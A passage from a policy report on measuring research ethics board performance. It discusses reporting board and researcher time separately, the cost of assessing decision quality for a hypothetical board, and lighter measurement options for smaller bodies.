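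Publishing the board's time and the researchers' time separately also helps. Rachel Lally told the OHRP and FDA webinar that Penn State's analysts had improved their own turnaround time but found that researchers were taking longer. When the University of Michigan's combined median for expedited review at its health and behavioral board rose from 18 days to 33 between fiscal 2024 and 2025, readers couldn't tell whose time had increased.

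Measurement is expensive. Rosenfeld warns that routinely assessing the quality of decisions would require more staff or take existing staff away from reviewing. For the invented board, the 30 test proposals might take 1,200 hours of expert time and the 40 duplicate reviews another 1,000, which would cost $220,000 at $100 an hour. The register, coding, inspections and surveys might bring the total to $300,000. This is 30% of the office's $1 million budget but only 2% to 6% of the total burden. The measurement would be worth the money if it let the board safely stop reviewing a few dozen proposals a year, since each costs $7,500 before counting any delay.

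A smaller body could share test proposals with other bodies, code only a random sample of changes and run its survey every second year. It should still complete the baseline and the register in full. Test proposals can wait until the second year, but the body can't later observe research that took place before it existed.
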